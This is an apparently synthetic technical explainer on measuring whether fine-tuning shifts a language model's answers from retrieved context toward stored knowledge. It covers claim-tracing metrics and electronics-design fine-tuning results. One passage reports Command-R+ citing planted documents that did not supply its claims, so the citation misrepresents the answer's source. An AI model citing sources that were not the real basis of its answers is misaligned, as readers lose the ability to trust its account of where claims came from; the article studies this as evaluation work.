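# Measuring whether fine-tuning moves a language model's answers from supplied context toward its own stored knowledge

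## Two sources for one answer: the context and the model's memory

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece (a token) at a time. It can draw the answer to a factual question from two sources: the text in its prompt, and its weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training and which store much of its factual knowledge. Developers who build a question-answering system on company manuals or medical guidelines usually want the answer to come from the prompt, because they can update, check and cite the documents there. Further training, or fine-tuning, can change which source the model uses, sometimes unintentionally. *ChipLingo* (2026), which describes a training framework for models used in chip design, reports that a model's use of retrieved text may degrade notably after training on the domain. Such a change is hard to detect, mostly because the two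 sources often contain the same facts.

### Memory, retrieval and fine-tuning

Parametric knowledge, usually called "memory" for short, is what a model can state when nothing in the prompt supplies it. The name comes from "parameters", another word for weights. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, contrast it with contextual knowledge, which comes from the prompt or from retrieved evidence. No single weight holds a fact, and whether a model can produce one may depend on the phrasing of the question. Researchers therefore test for parametric knowledge by asking without the document, preferably in more than one way. Brink and colleagues tried three prompt formats on names from Wikipedia passages and counted a name as known if the model produced it with any of them. Three open models with seven or eight billion weights each recalled roughly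 half of the names.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a model knowledge when a question arrives. *RAGExplorer* (2026) describes the usual stages. Software cuts documents into chunks, and an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. The system then finds the chunks whose vectors are closest to the question's vector, sometimes re-orders them with a second model, and adds them to the prompt with the question. These chunks are the supplied context, though nothing in the procedure forces the model to use them. The user's request is also in the prompt but does not count as supplied context, which matters when an answer merely repeats what the user wrote. RAG leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the document collection can change from day to day, whereas a fine-tuned model's knowledge stays fixed at the time of training, as *DeepV*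 (2025), a retrieval system for hardware code, points out.

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, typically prompts paired with the desired responses. Each step adjusts the weights to make the desired response more probable. This can store new facts, and it can also teach habits, such as copying from a document or ignoring it. Even training meant only to add facts changes both. According to *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), the same training on new facts can lead to different retrieval later, depending on which forms of request appeared in the model's earlier training, so a model can store a fact and still fail to retrieve it.

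Updating every weight of a large model costs a lot of computation and memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper form of fine-tuning that inserts small trainable modules into selected layers, as *Transforming External Knowledge into Triplets for Enhanced Retrieval in RAG of LLMs* (2026) summarises it, and leaves the original weights frozen. Take one weight matrix W with d rows and k columns. Up to a scaling factor, the adapted layer uses

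W′ = W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is small. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and r = 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. An experimenter can also take BA away again and compare the same model with and without it. Frozen weights do not mean unchanged behaviour, though. The sum W + BA is what processes the prompt, so a LoRA adapter can shift a model toward memory or toward context just as full fine-tuning can.

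### Support, contribution and truth

"Did this answer come from the document?" runs together three questions:

- **Support.** Does the document state or entail the claim? This is a relation between two texts.
- **Contribution.** Did the document make the model produce the claim? This is a causal question about one run of one model.
- **Truth.** Is the claim correct?

In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguished sources that support an answer (corroborative attribution) from sources that contributed to it (contributive attribution). They note that corroborative attribution does not depend on the model, since the same sources would support the same sentence if a different model had written it. A support score can therefore reflect a change that fine-tuning made to an answer's text, but it cannot show what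 in the model caused the change. Contributive attribution is counterfactual and concerns how the output would differ if a source had been missing from the training data. Brink and colleagues apply the term to the choice between prompt and weights, where the natural comparison is with the same model run with the document removed or altered.

This table uses the claim "The capital of France is Paris" to show how the answers to the three questions combine. Its three documents come from *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026), which used documents of one sentence each. The table assumes a model that can name the capital of France unaided.

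| Document in the prompt | Model's answer | Supported by the document? | True? | Source of the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is Paris." | Paris | Yes | Yes | Document or memory: the output does not settle it |
| "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | Paris | No | Yes | Memory |
| "The capital of France is Tokyo." | Paris | No, contradicted | Yes | Memory |
| "The capital of France is Tokyo." | Tokyo | Yes | No | Document |

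The answer a model gives after reading the Tokyo document depends partly on its instructions. Afendulev and colleagues told their four models to follow a relevant document even when it contradicted their own knowledge, so the expected answer was Tokyo. The models' answers, and their later reports of where those answers came from, matched expectations in 92–100% of runs, except for OLMo-3-7B with irrelevant documents. Its rate was 81–82%, mainly because of refusals to answer.

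A document can affect an answer without supplying the fact in it, because it can lead the model to refuse. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) took questions that a Qwen model and a Llama model answered correctly with no context, then added what the paper calls a broken context and a prompt that permitted the models to use their own knowledge. Accuracy fell to 66.2% for Qwen and 68.3% for Llama, and most of the losses were abstentions. When the context led to a wrong fact, accuracy fell to 8.2% for Qwen, which mostly copied the wrong fact, and 12.0% for Llama, which mostly gave no answer. So an irrelevant document may stop a model from answering "Paris" even when memory is the only possible source of that answer.

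The first row of the table is the hardest to interpret. With the supporting document in the prompt, a model that reads the answer and a model that recalls it both write "Paris". If the model still answers "Paris" without the document, memory could have produced the answer alone, but the model may still have read it from the document when it had one, since either source was enough.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *The Attribution Blind Spot*. When reading the document and recalling training data would yield equally plausible text, inspecting the output cannot show which one the model did. Their detection method compares the model's internal states with and without the document, but they say it does not certify the source of any single answer. They also note that retrieval collections often cover material that was in the training data. The recall rate that Brink and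 colleagues measured suggests how common the problem is. If a mid-sized model can already produce about half of the sampled names from Wikipedia, a system that retrieves from Wikipedia will often face it. Fine-tuning a model on a company's manuals and then retrieving from the same manuals creates the overlap deliberately.

Whether an answer is true is a separate question from whether the document supports it and whether the model took it from the document. The answer "Tokyo" is false, even though the document supports it and supplied it. Memory can also be wrong, and if the document contains the same mistake, we can't tell which source the error came from, just as we couldn't with "Paris". Brink and colleagues found that answers from the wrong source were more often incorrect, but that answers from the right source could still be incorrect.

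An answer is faithful to its context when it agrees with the context and also depends on it. "Tokyo" is faithful by that definition. Much of the literature uses the word for agreement alone. The difference matters in practice when a system attaches citations to its answers.

### Correct citations and faithful citations

Readers may assume that a claim came from the document it cites. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the claim. It is faithful if the document was also among those retrieved and had a causal effect on the claim, so a citation can be correct without being faithful.

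Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked "What is the capital of Germany?" and given two retrieved documents, one that names Berlin as the capital and one that praises Berlin's night-life. Ideally, the model takes its answer from the first document and cites it. But it may instead produce "Berlin" from memory, then look for a document that agrees and cite the same one, which they call post-rationalization. The answer and citation are the same in both cases, but in the second the answer didn't come from the cited document. In a cruder version, the model cites the night-life document only because it contains the word "Berlin".

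To look for this behaviour, the experimenters tested Command-R+, a model with 104 billion weights that Cohere had trained to write answers with citations. They gave it real users' questions, each with five retrieved Wikipedia passages, and collected the phrases to which it attached citations, which had a median length of four tokens. They then planted a phrase in a document where it made no sense and ran the question again. For example, one question asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. When the experimenters added the name "Carl Weathers" to a text about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, Command-R+ cited that text as well.

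When the original phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the planted document 12% of the time if that document came from an unrelated question, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but never cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for some other claim. To check whether the planted documents contained the claim, the team supplied the planted document alone. The model then reproduced the phrase in 14–21% of cases, compared with 30–43% with documents it had originally cited, so most planted documents probably did not contain the claim.

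The paper's abstract presents the 57% figure as the share of citations that lack faithfulness, but the experiment measured how often Command-R+ cites planted words under the conditions most likely to produce such citations, not the error rate of its ordinary citations. The test also doesn't show that the answers came from memory. The passages that originally supported each phrase stayed in the prompt, so the model may well have taken the answer from one of them and then added a superfluous citation by matching words. The experiment does show that the model can cite a document that was not the source of its claim. Counting citations before and after fine-tuning would therefore be a poor measure of reliance on context, because training could teach a model to cite more without using the context more.

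### Comparing models before and after training

Any statement that fine-tuning moved a model toward memory must identify the starting model, and the usual term, "base model", is ambiguous. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text to produce a raw pretrained model. They then commonly fine-tune it on instructions paired with suitable responses to produce an instruction-tuned, or "instruct", model. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) uses "base" for the raw pretrained model and compares it with its instruct version. *Parametric Knowledge and Retrieval Behavior in RAG Fine-Tuning for Electronic Design Automation* (Oestreich, Bley and colleagues, 2026) uses "base" for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has already been instruction-tuned, and adds LoRA adapters to it. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) uses "base"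 relative to the experiment, for the model that has not yet trained on the test documents.

Whether a study compares a fine-tuned model with the raw or the instruct version can reverse its conclusion. Pandere and colleagues found that instruct models followed a false one-sentence context much less often than the raw versions did. If a company fine-tunes such an instruct model, the result may follow context more than the instruct version but less than the raw one. The model has then moved toward context if the comparison is with the instruct version, but toward memory if it is with the raw one. The difference between raw and instruct versions also varies in direction. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026), raw models mostly followed contradicting context as much as their instruct versions or more, but the instruct version of Qwen3-8B followed it 18.1% more than the raw one.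 "Starting model" is a safer term for the checkpoint (the saved set of weights) that precedes the fine-tuning under study, provided that the study names the exact checkpoint.

Researchers can use four kinds of method to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. Claim tracing, as used by Oestreich and colleagues, splits an answer into single facts and checks whether each is supported by the context, the user's request or a reference, which is a gold answer that the model does not see. Removal methods delete parts of the context and record how the answer or its probability changes, to estimate how much those parts contributed. However, Trinh and colleagues show that a supporting passage can score near zero because the model already has the fact in its weights. Conflict tests, such as those of Pandere and colleagues, put a falsehood like the Tokyo sentence into the context, so researchers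 can tell from the answer which source the model used. These tests measure which source the model chooses when the two conflict, and it may behave differently when they agree. Probes are small classifiers trained on a model's internal states to predict where an answer came from. Researchers can run them even on the "Paris" case, where the source can't be identified from the text, but Brink and colleagues trained theirs on examples built to leave only one source available, so applying them to an answer that had both is extrapolation.

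## Tracing each claim to the reference, the user's request or the context

A long answer usually mixes several sources, so assigning the whole answer to one source would tell us little. In the task that Oestreich and colleagues studied, a user briefly describes an electronic device and the model writes a full project description. On average, the request has 170 tokens, the matching context 228 and the reference 848. A good answer therefore has to repeat some of the request, use some of the context and add much that neither contains. Their pipeline, TriFEX (Fact Triple Extraction + Evaluation), looks for each fact of the answer in these three texts. This measures whether a text supports a fact, not whether the model took the fact from that text.

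### Earlier work on single claims

The main components of TriFEX date from 2024, when Hu, Ru and colleagues tested in *RefChecker* which unit of text works best for checking an answer against a source. They collected 2,100 answers from seven models, had people label the facts in them, and ran seven automatic checkers on whole answers, sentences, shorter phrases and claim triples. A claim triple is one fact written as subject, relation and object, such as (regulator, maximum current, 5 A). Checking sentences instead of whole answers raised the average score by 5 points, and checking triples raised it by about 10. Phrases scored 3.5 points lower than sentences, partly because they can overlap. Overlap would also distort any count of where claims come from, since the same fact could be counted twice.

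Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGChecker*, used the same extractor and checker to diagnose whole RAG systems. A language model extracts the claims from an answer and from the gold answer, then decides which texts entail each claim. Their measure of memory is self-knowledge, the share of an answer's claims that the gold answer entails but no retrieved chunk does. They reasoned that such a claim can only have come from the model. Across eight systems (two retrievers, each paired with four models), self-knowledge was between 0.8% and 3.4%.

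To validate RAGChecker, Ru and colleagues had annotators compare 280 pairs of answers. Its scores correlated with the annotators' overall preferences at 0.62, compared with 0.70 between two annotators and 0.48 for the best competing measure. But the annotators judged correctness, completeness and overall quality, so these results give little evidence about the accuracy of RAGChecker's self-knowledge score.

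Around the same time, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024), in *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, estimated how much models add from memory when memory and context agree. They built a dataset, WikiAtomic, by taking 50 single-fact sentences from each of 200 Wikipedia articles. They gave nine models between 2 and 50 of these sentences and asked for an account of the topic. They then used an entailment model, which estimates whether one text implies another, to score each fact in the answer against the context, and counted any fact that scored below 0.5 as parametric. For example, GPT-4o repeated the four sentences it received about the Boeing 717, and its added claim that the aircraft can carry up to 117 passengers counted as parametric.

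Tao and colleagues found that with 30 or more sentences of context, models' answers were on average 67% contextual and 33% parametric, meaning drawn from the model's stored knowledge. The parametric part nearly disappeared when they told the models to use only the context, so the split depends heavily on the instruction. They also checked the parametric sentences against Wikipedia, which separated how much a model adds from how often its additions are right, a distinction TriFEX also makes.

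In *Lost-in-the-Later*, a follow-up covering English, Spanish and Danish, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025) found a contextual share of about 70–75% for most models in English, but only about 55% for two reasoning models. They say their "parametric" label describes only behaviour and can include new inferences as well as memorised facts. Both studies divide answers into contextual and parametric shares that sum to 100%, with no category for the user's request. This hardly matters when the request is just a topic name, but in the electronics task this split would count everything the model copied from the request as memory.

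### How TriFEX labels a claim

TriFEX first converts the answer, reference, context and request into claim triples. It does this with Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, a language model with 80 billion weights. Detailed instructions tell the model to put exactly one fact in each triple, and not to invent anything or alter numbers and units.

The same step normalises subjects and relations, so that differences in wording do not hide a match. "The Power Stage Modules" becomes "power stage module", and "shall", "must" and "will" all become "shall". This can remove too much. One example in the instructions turns a required "peak power conversion efficiency greater than 85%" into the triple (System, shall maintain ≥, 85% across 100 to 425 VDC), which omits the word "efficiency" and so no longer shows what has to stay above 85%.

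Next, the pipeline searches for possible evidence. A small embedding model turns the triples into vectors. For each triple in the answer, the software then selects the seven closest candidates by cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction. Two come from the request, two from the context and three from the reference. Selecting only seven limits the computation, because an answer with 50 triples needs 350 comparisons however long the sources are. Even so, evaluating a sample of 512 test examples took about 100 hours of computing on H100 chips.

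Finally, a language-model judge (Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct) reads each triple with its candidates and lists any candidates that support it. The triple gets the label of every source with a candidate on the list, so one claim can have two or three labels.

The judge is instructed to list the minimal set of candidates needed to support the claim, which fits badly with this design. If the request and the context both state a fact, either is enough, so a judge that follows the instruction will leave one out, and the share credited to that source will be too low. The error is worse if the judge keeps only the reference candidate, because the claim will look like correct recall even though the prompt contained it. Oestreich and colleagues report large overlaps between sources, so the judge evidently listed more than one source in many cases, but the number of sources it left out is unknown.

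### The measures, worked through on ten claims

Suppose a user asks for a sealed 5 A power supply for a car, running from the 12 V battery. The retrieved text describes a regulator chip, the reference describes a complete design in 14 triples, and the model's answer contains ten triples. The judge labels them like this:

| | Claim in the answer | Request | Context | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
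| 1 | power supply, output current, 5 A | Yes | | Yes |
| 2 | power supply, application, car | Yes | | Yes |
| 3 | enclosure, type, sealed | Yes | | |
| 4 | power supply, input voltage, 12 V | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | regulator, has, thermal shutdown | | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | regulator, comes with, evaluation software | | Yes | |
| 7 | input stage, has, reverse-polarity protection | | | Yes |
| 8 | output filter, uses, ceramic capacitors | | | Yes |
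| 9 | circuit board, has, four layers | | | Yes |
| 10 | output, has, 7 A fuse | | | |

Let G be the set of triples in the answer, and let R, C and U be the subsets of G that the reference, the context and the user's request support. P is the subset that neither the context nor the request supports, or G \ (C ∪ U) in set notation. Here P contains claims 7 to 10. Writing n( ) for the number of triples in a set, and N for the number of triples in the reference, the measures are:

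| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reference precision | n(R) / n(G) | 7/10 = 70% |
| Reference recall | n(R) / N | 7/14 = 50% |
| Context utilization (CU) | n(C) / n(G) | 3/10 = 30% |
| User utilization (UU) | n(U) / n(G) | 4/10 = 40% |
| Parametric rate (PR) | n(P) / n(G) | 4/10 = 40% |
| Parametric knowledge precision (PKP) | n(R ∩ P) / n(P) | 3/4 = 75% |
| Self-knowledge (SK) | n(R ∩ P) / n(G) | 3/10 = 30% |

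PR is the share of the answer that the prompt does not account for. PKP is the share of those unaccounted-for claims that the reference confirms. Multiplying them cancels n(P):

PKP × PR = [n(R ∩ P) / n(P)] × [n(P) / n(G)] = n(R ∩ P) / n(G) = SK

In the example, 75% × 40% = 30%.

CU, UU and PR add up to 110% here because claim 4, the input voltage, counts toward both CU and UU. In general, their sum is 100% plus the share of claims that both the context and the request support. For real answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, given relevant context and before any fine-tuning, Oestreich and colleagues report a CU of 30.77%, a UU of 37.01% and a PR of 42.70%. These sum to 110.48%, so the judge found about a tenth of the claims in both the context and the request. The model's PKP was 51.48%, and multiplying that by PR gives its SK of 21.98%.

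Reference recall can rise even when the answer covers no more of the reference, because its numerator counts triples in the answer and its denominator counts triples in the reference. If the extractor had split claim 7 into two triples, recall would have risen from 7/14 to 8/14. RAGChecker avoids this by counting how many claims of the gold answer appear in the response. Both frameworks combine precision and recall into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 58% in the example.

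The two frameworks also name their metrics differently. TriFEX's "context utilization" (CU) is called "faithfulness" in RAGChecker, where it means only agreement with the context. RAGChecker's own "context utilization" is the share of gold-answer claims in the retrieved text that appear in the answer. If the toy context had contained four facts from the reference and the answer had used two, RAGChecker's context utilization would be 50%, while TriFEX's CU is 30%. Self-knowledge differs too, because Ru and colleagues exclude only claims found in retrieved chunks. Claims 1 and 2 would therefore count as self-knowledge even though they come straight from the request, and the score would be 50% instead of 30%.

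### Why self-knowledge needs two parts

SK can change when the model's knowledge does not. When Ru and colleagues replaced a keyword-based retriever (BM25) with a stronger one based on embeddings in RAGChecker, GPT-4's SK fell from 3.4% to 1.4%, though its weights were the same. The better retriever supplied more of the relevant facts, so fewer correct claims were missing from the retrieved text. A researcher who saw such a fall after fine-tuning might wrongly conclude that the model had forgotten something.

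Oestreich and colleagues introduced PKP, the share of unsupported claims that are correct, to remove this dependence. It removes much of it but probably not all. RAGChecker also reports the share of claims that neither the chunks nor the gold answer support, so a rough counterpart of PKP can be calculated from its averages. For GPT-4, this counterpart fell from about 28% with the weaker retriever to about 20% with the stronger one, and it fell for the other three models too. A likely reason is that good retrieval supplies true facts, which moves correct claims out of the unsupported group and leaves a higher proportion of invented ones. In the electronics experiments, PKP was much steadier than SK across retrieval conditions, though not constant.

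SK also cannot be compared across tasks. The untuned 7B model's SK of 21.98% is several times any value in RAGChecker's results, but this does not show that the model knows more than GPT-4. Ru and colleagues gave their models twenty chunks of 300 tokens each, which left little to add from memory. The electronics models received at most three chunks of 128 tokens and had to write a long document.

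### How accurate the labels are

Oestreich and colleagues checked extraction and attribution by hand. For extraction, they compared 1,024 triples, eight from each of 128 random examples, with the texts they came from and found that 97.19% were faithful. For attribution, they took 256 triples from answers and labeled whether each of the seven candidates was a source. The judge's labels matched theirs 80.13% of the time.

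An accuracy of about 80% is typical for this kind of work. The extractor and checker in RAGChecker matched human labels in 78.35% of cases when the context was clean, and in 71.75% when it contained irrelevant material. At an accuracy of 80%, about one label in five is wrong, and these errors bias a comparison of two models if they affect one more than the other.

Extraction precision shows that the triples are accurate, but the extractor may still have missed facts. If it missed one in the context, a claim that the model copied from there will look parametric. For the validation, four of the paper's authors divided the examples among themselves, so agreement between annotators was not measured. They also saw only the seven candidates that the judge saw, so the 80.13% doesn't account for errors that occurred because the right evidence was missing from those seven.

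### Where support and source come apart

PR is too high when supporting evidence falls outside the seven candidates. If a supporting triple ranks third among the context triples, the pipeline doesn't pass it to the judge, and the claim may then count as parametric. If the reference also supports the claim, it then counts as correct parametric knowledge. The risk grows with the length of the context, because the pipeline always selects only two context triples.

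Missing evidence can also affect one system more than another. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026) compared a RAG system with a model that browsed a wiki compiled from the same 24 papers. By mistake, the automatic claim checker read only the first 1,500 characters of the evidence the RAG system cited. On a sample of 100 claims, the checker agreed with one human annotator on 50 and with the other on 54. After Cochran corrected the error, those counts rose to 65 and 69, while the annotators agreed with each other on 94. By the annotators' labels, the evidence supported 78% of the RAG system's cited claims and 78% or 86% of the wiki system's, depending on the annotator. Cochran concluded that the analysis had not established an advantage for the wiki.

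Claims inferred from the prompt cause a similar error. Suppose the context gives an output of 5 V and the request asks for 5 A. The claim that the output is 25 W depends entirely on the prompt. But the judge must not infer anything the candidates do not explicitly state, so if it follows this rule, it will find no support in either text and the claim will raise PR.

PR also groups claims that contradict the context with claims that the context does not mention. Hu and colleagues labelled contradictions separately, but RAGChecker's measures drop the distinction and TriFEX records only support. The distinction would help detect a move toward memory, because a claim that contradicts the context is stronger evidence that the model disregarded it than a claim that the context does not mention.

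True claims that appear in none of the sources lower PKP. The 7 A fuse in claim 10 may be good engineering, but it counts the same as a made-up value. This problem is serious in a design task, where the reference is only one of many acceptable answers. Moreover, GPT-4o wrote the references from manufacturers' product descriptions. In one published example, the manufacturer describes a test board for an analog-to-digital converter. GPT-4o turned it into a fictional "AquaDigital Spectrum Analyzer" and listed medical imaging among its applications, which the manufacturer's text does not mention. A model would gain a confirmed parametric claim for proposing medical imaging but not for proposing radar. PKP can therefore rise because a model has learned more electronics or because it has learned what GPT-4o tends to write about electronics.

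The most serious problem for detecting a change of source is that TriFEX counts a fact toward CU if the context states it, even when the model recalled it. In the example, the model may have known that the regulator has thermal shutdown (claim 5) without reading it in the context. If fine-tuning taught a model the product descriptions, the model could stop using the context for those facts while its CU stayed the same. This is more likely with the electronics data because the context, reference and request share many facts. GPT-4o wrote each reference from the product description that serves as context, then summarised the reference to make the request.

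Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, estimated how often models recall such facts. They took answers containing a number, typically a date, that also appeared in the retrieved passages, replaced the number in the passages with a false one, and asked again. If the model repeated the original number, they concluded that it had used memory. The instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B, which Oestreich and colleagues fine-tuned, repeated the original number for 8.2% of the claims that gave a clear result. Across six models the rate ranged from 1.2% to 15.7%. It also depended on how far the replacement was from the original number. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when dates moved by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved by 120 to 200 years.

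Abbas and colleagues then tried to pick out the recalled claims with an entailment model, but the results were indistinguishable from chance for all six models. They attribute this to support checking itself, since a model that answers from memory will cite a passage that agrees with it. Their explanation holds for ordinary passages, where recalled and copied claims have the same support. But in this test the entailment model read the altered passages, which no longer contained the recalled number. A better checker should have detected the mismatch, so part of the failure was probably due to the checker.

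The 8.2% covers only cases in which the model answered from memory despite a passage that contradicted it. Memory may contribute more often when the passage agrees with it. Without any passages, Qwen2.5-7B could still produce the original number for 220 of 425 claims, so memory alone could have supplied about half of the answers that a support check would have credited to the context.

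## What claim tracing showed before and after fine-tuning

Oestreich and colleagues used TriFEX to compare one starting model with five fine-tuned versions of it. When the prompt held relevant context, the fine-tuned models gave much shorter answers, and the number of claims that the context supported did not go up. The context supported a larger share of their claims, and fewer claims lacked any support in the prompt, so the results can look like a move from memory toward context even without a rise in context-supported claims.

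### Five training mixtures

The starting model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. From about 14,000 manufacturers' descriptions of electronic designs, Oestreich and colleagues produced about 12,000 synthetic examples. They trained five LoRA adapters to write the reference, all with the same rank (16) and learning rate. What differed was the context that came with the request during training, which took four forms:

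- **No context:** the prompt holds only the request.
- **Relevant context:** the manufacturer's description behind the reference, in up to three chunks.
- **Irrelevant context:** three random chunks from the collection.
- **Noisy context:** three chunks that can mix relevant and random ones.

Two variants trained on each example twice, one with no context and the other with relevant context only. The RAFT variant trained on each example once with noisy context and once with irrelevant context, and the PA-RAG variant once with relevant context and once with irrelevant context. The "all" variant trained on each example in all four forms. It therefore took twice as many training steps as the others, and longer training may partly explain its results.

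The electronics study borrowed only part of each of two published recipes, RAFT and PA-RAG. In *RAFT* (2024), Zhang, Patil and colleagues trained a Llama model on questions that each came with several documents. For some fraction of the questions, one document contained the answer and the rest were distractors. For the remaining questions, every document was a distractor, which pushed the model to memorise the answer. The best fraction of questions with an answer document ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the dataset. The training answers also reasoned step by step and quoted the documents. Without this reasoning, the model's score on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia, fell from 35.28 to 25.62. The electronics study's version of RAFT omits the reasoned answers and pairs every example with both kinds of context, whereas the original assigned each question to one kind.

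Bhushan, Nandwani and colleagues (2025) set out to correct that fixed assignment in *Systematic Knowledge Injection into Large Language Models via Diverse Augmentation*. They argued that a model will learn to read the answers to some questions and memorise the answers to others, depending on which context accompanied each question. Their PA-RAG recipe therefore mixes relevant and irrelevant context across several paraphrased answers to the same question. It also adds a phrase that names the subject area, and some general examples to limit forgetting. The paraphrases mattered most. Without them, the share of the gold answer's words that the model reproduced fell from 77.6% to 72.0% on one of the two test books, while removing either of the other additions lowered it by about one point or less. The electronics variant uses only the mixture of contexts, so its results are weak evidence about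 the full recipe.

Oestreich and colleagues tested each model on about 1,000 requests kept out of training, presenting each request with no context, with relevant context, with irrelevant context and with noisy context. They chose the contexts themselves instead of using a retriever. Each model wrote one answer per prompt, always choosing the most probable next token. The researchers then traced the claims in 128 answers per condition for each model.

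Five runs of the starting model gave average standard deviations between about 0.4 and 1.5 percentage points, depending on the metric, so differences of a point or two between variants mean little. These runs also don't measure how much retraining the adapters would change the results.

### Results that text-similarity scores missed

The table gives the main results in percent.

| Model | CU, relevant context | PR, relevant context | SK, relevant context | PKP, relevant context | F1, relevant context | CU, irrelevant context | F1, irrelevant context |
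|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.77 | 42.70 | 21.98 | 51.48 | 62.59 | 9.46 | 59.14 |
| No context | 36.43 | 37.85 | 28.06 | 74.14 | 63.95 | 6.15 | 65.78 |
| Relevant only | 37.40 | 35.56 | 26.61 | 74.85 | 66.12 | 38.79 | 31.68 |
| RAFT | 41.13 | 31.79 | 23.43 | 73.71 | 66.59 | 3.26 | 67.31 |
| PA-RAG | 41.31 | 32.22 | 24.26 | 75.29 | 68.79 | 2.95 | 67.60 |
| All | 36.56 | 38.35 | 28.21 | 73.56 | 68.30 | 3.75 | 70.07 |

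With relevant context, every variant had a higher CU, a lower PR and a much higher PKP than the starting model. The main exception to the general improvement was the relevant-only variant, whose F1 fell by 27.5 points on irrelevant context.

The usual automatic scores did not reflect that collapse. In the same cell, ROUGE-1, which counts the words an answer shares with the reference, rose by 3.8 points. ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of shared words in the same order (with gaps allowed), rose by 0.6, and BERTScore, which compares words by their vectors, did not change. Oestreich and colleagues think the answers still resembled the references in wording, which hid the false content. That is plausible, because the one reference they print in full is largely stock phrasing about modular architecture, seamless interaction and a stable power supply. If a model has learned this style,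 its answers will share many words with the reference even when they describe the wrong device.

Other work suggests that these scores track correctness poorly. When Ru and colleagues validated RAGChecker, ROUGE-L correlated with annotators' judgements of correctness at 0.32 and BERTScore at 0.30, compared with 0.50 for the claim-based score.

F1 can also hide changes in precision and recall. With noisy context, the relevant-only variant's recall was about 11 points below the starting model's, while its precision was more than 7 points above. These changes almost cancelled out, so F1 fell only from 62.05% to 61.86%. Anyone comparing models before and after fine-tuning therefore needs to see precision and recall separately.

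### Less memory by one measure, more by another

Claim tracing can give results that seem contradictory, as when the starting model is compared with the PA-RAG variant, both with relevant context. PR fell from 42.70% to 32.22%, so a smaller part of the answer came from outside the prompt, and a researcher who reported only PR would conclude that the model used its memory less after training. But SK rose from 21.98% to 24.26%, which alone would lead to the opposite conclusion.

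The contradiction disappears when PR is split into claims that the reference confirms and claims that it does not. The confirmed part is SK, so the unconfirmed part is PR minus SK:

- Before: 42.70 = 21.98 confirmed + 20.72 unconfirmed
- After: 32.22 = 24.26 confirmed + 7.96 unconfirmed

The whole fall in PR came from unconfirmed claims, whose share of the answer dropped by more than 60%. The share of confirmed claims rose by 2.3 points, which is not far above the variation between repeated runs. PKP therefore rose from 51.48% to 75.29%.

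Some unconfirmed claims are not made up, so the drop in such claims does not show that the model became more accurate or more attentive to the context. The model may only have learned which topics GPT-4o usually covers.

SK also depends heavily on what is in the prompt. The starting model's SK was 32.86% with no context and 29.61% with irrelevant context, but only 21.98% with relevant context and 21.87% with noisy context. The study's text says SK is higher with relevant and noisy context, but its table contradicts this for the starting model and for every variant except the relevant-only one. The table's pattern also matches the results of Ru and colleagues, in which SK fell as retrieval improved.

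To find out which component causes this variation, Oestreich and colleagues took logarithms, which turn the product SK = PKP × PR into a sum:

log SK = log PKP + log PR

The variance of log SK is then the sum of the variance of log PKP, the variance of log PR, and twice their covariance. Across retrieval conditions, PR accounted for about 75% of the variation, PKP for about 19%, and the covariance for the rest. They conclude that SK mostly reflects how often a model uses its memory, and that PKP is the steadier measure of the model's stored knowledge.

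The published values support a stronger version of this conclusion. Pooling the five variants' variation across the four test conditions reproduces the 75% for PR and 19% for PKP. Without the relevant-only variant, PR accounts for about 90% and PKP for about 1%. Nearly all of PKP's contribution therefore comes from the relevant-only variant, whose PKP fell to 43.58% on irrelevant context but stayed above 73% in the other conditions.

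This decomposition describes how SK varies with the context, but not how fine-tuning changes it. On relevant context, PKP was 46% higher in the PA-RAG variant than in the starting model, and PR was 25% lower. Multiplying the two changes (1.46 × 0.75) gives the 10% rise in SK.

### From shares to counts

CU, PR and SK are all shares of the answer's claims, so each can change when the total number of claims changes. Oestreich and colleagues attribute the loss of recall to the fine-tuned models' much shorter answers. The shorter answers affect how CU should be interpreted just as much.

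They do not give the number of claims in each cell in their main results, but precision and recall together reveal the relative number. Recall is n(R)/N and precision is n(R)/n(G), so dividing one by the other leaves the number of generated claims per reference claim:

recall / precision = n(G) / N

For the starting model with relevant context, 74.25/54.09 = 1.373, so it wrote about 1.37 claims for every claim in the reference. For the PA-RAG variant, 69.11/68.48 = 1.009. If both models face the same references, the variant wrote 1.009/1.373 = 0.735 times as many claims, or about 26% fewer. Multiplying its shares by 0.735 puts them on the scale of the original answer:

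| Type of claim | Share before | Share after | Number before | Number after, per 100 original claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The context supports it | 30.77% | 41.31% | 30.8 | 30.4 |
| The request supports it | 37.01% | 38.14% | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| Neither does, but the reference confirms it | 21.98% | 24.26% | 22.0 | 17.8 |
| None of the three texts supports it | 20.72% | 7.96% | 20.7 | 5.9 |
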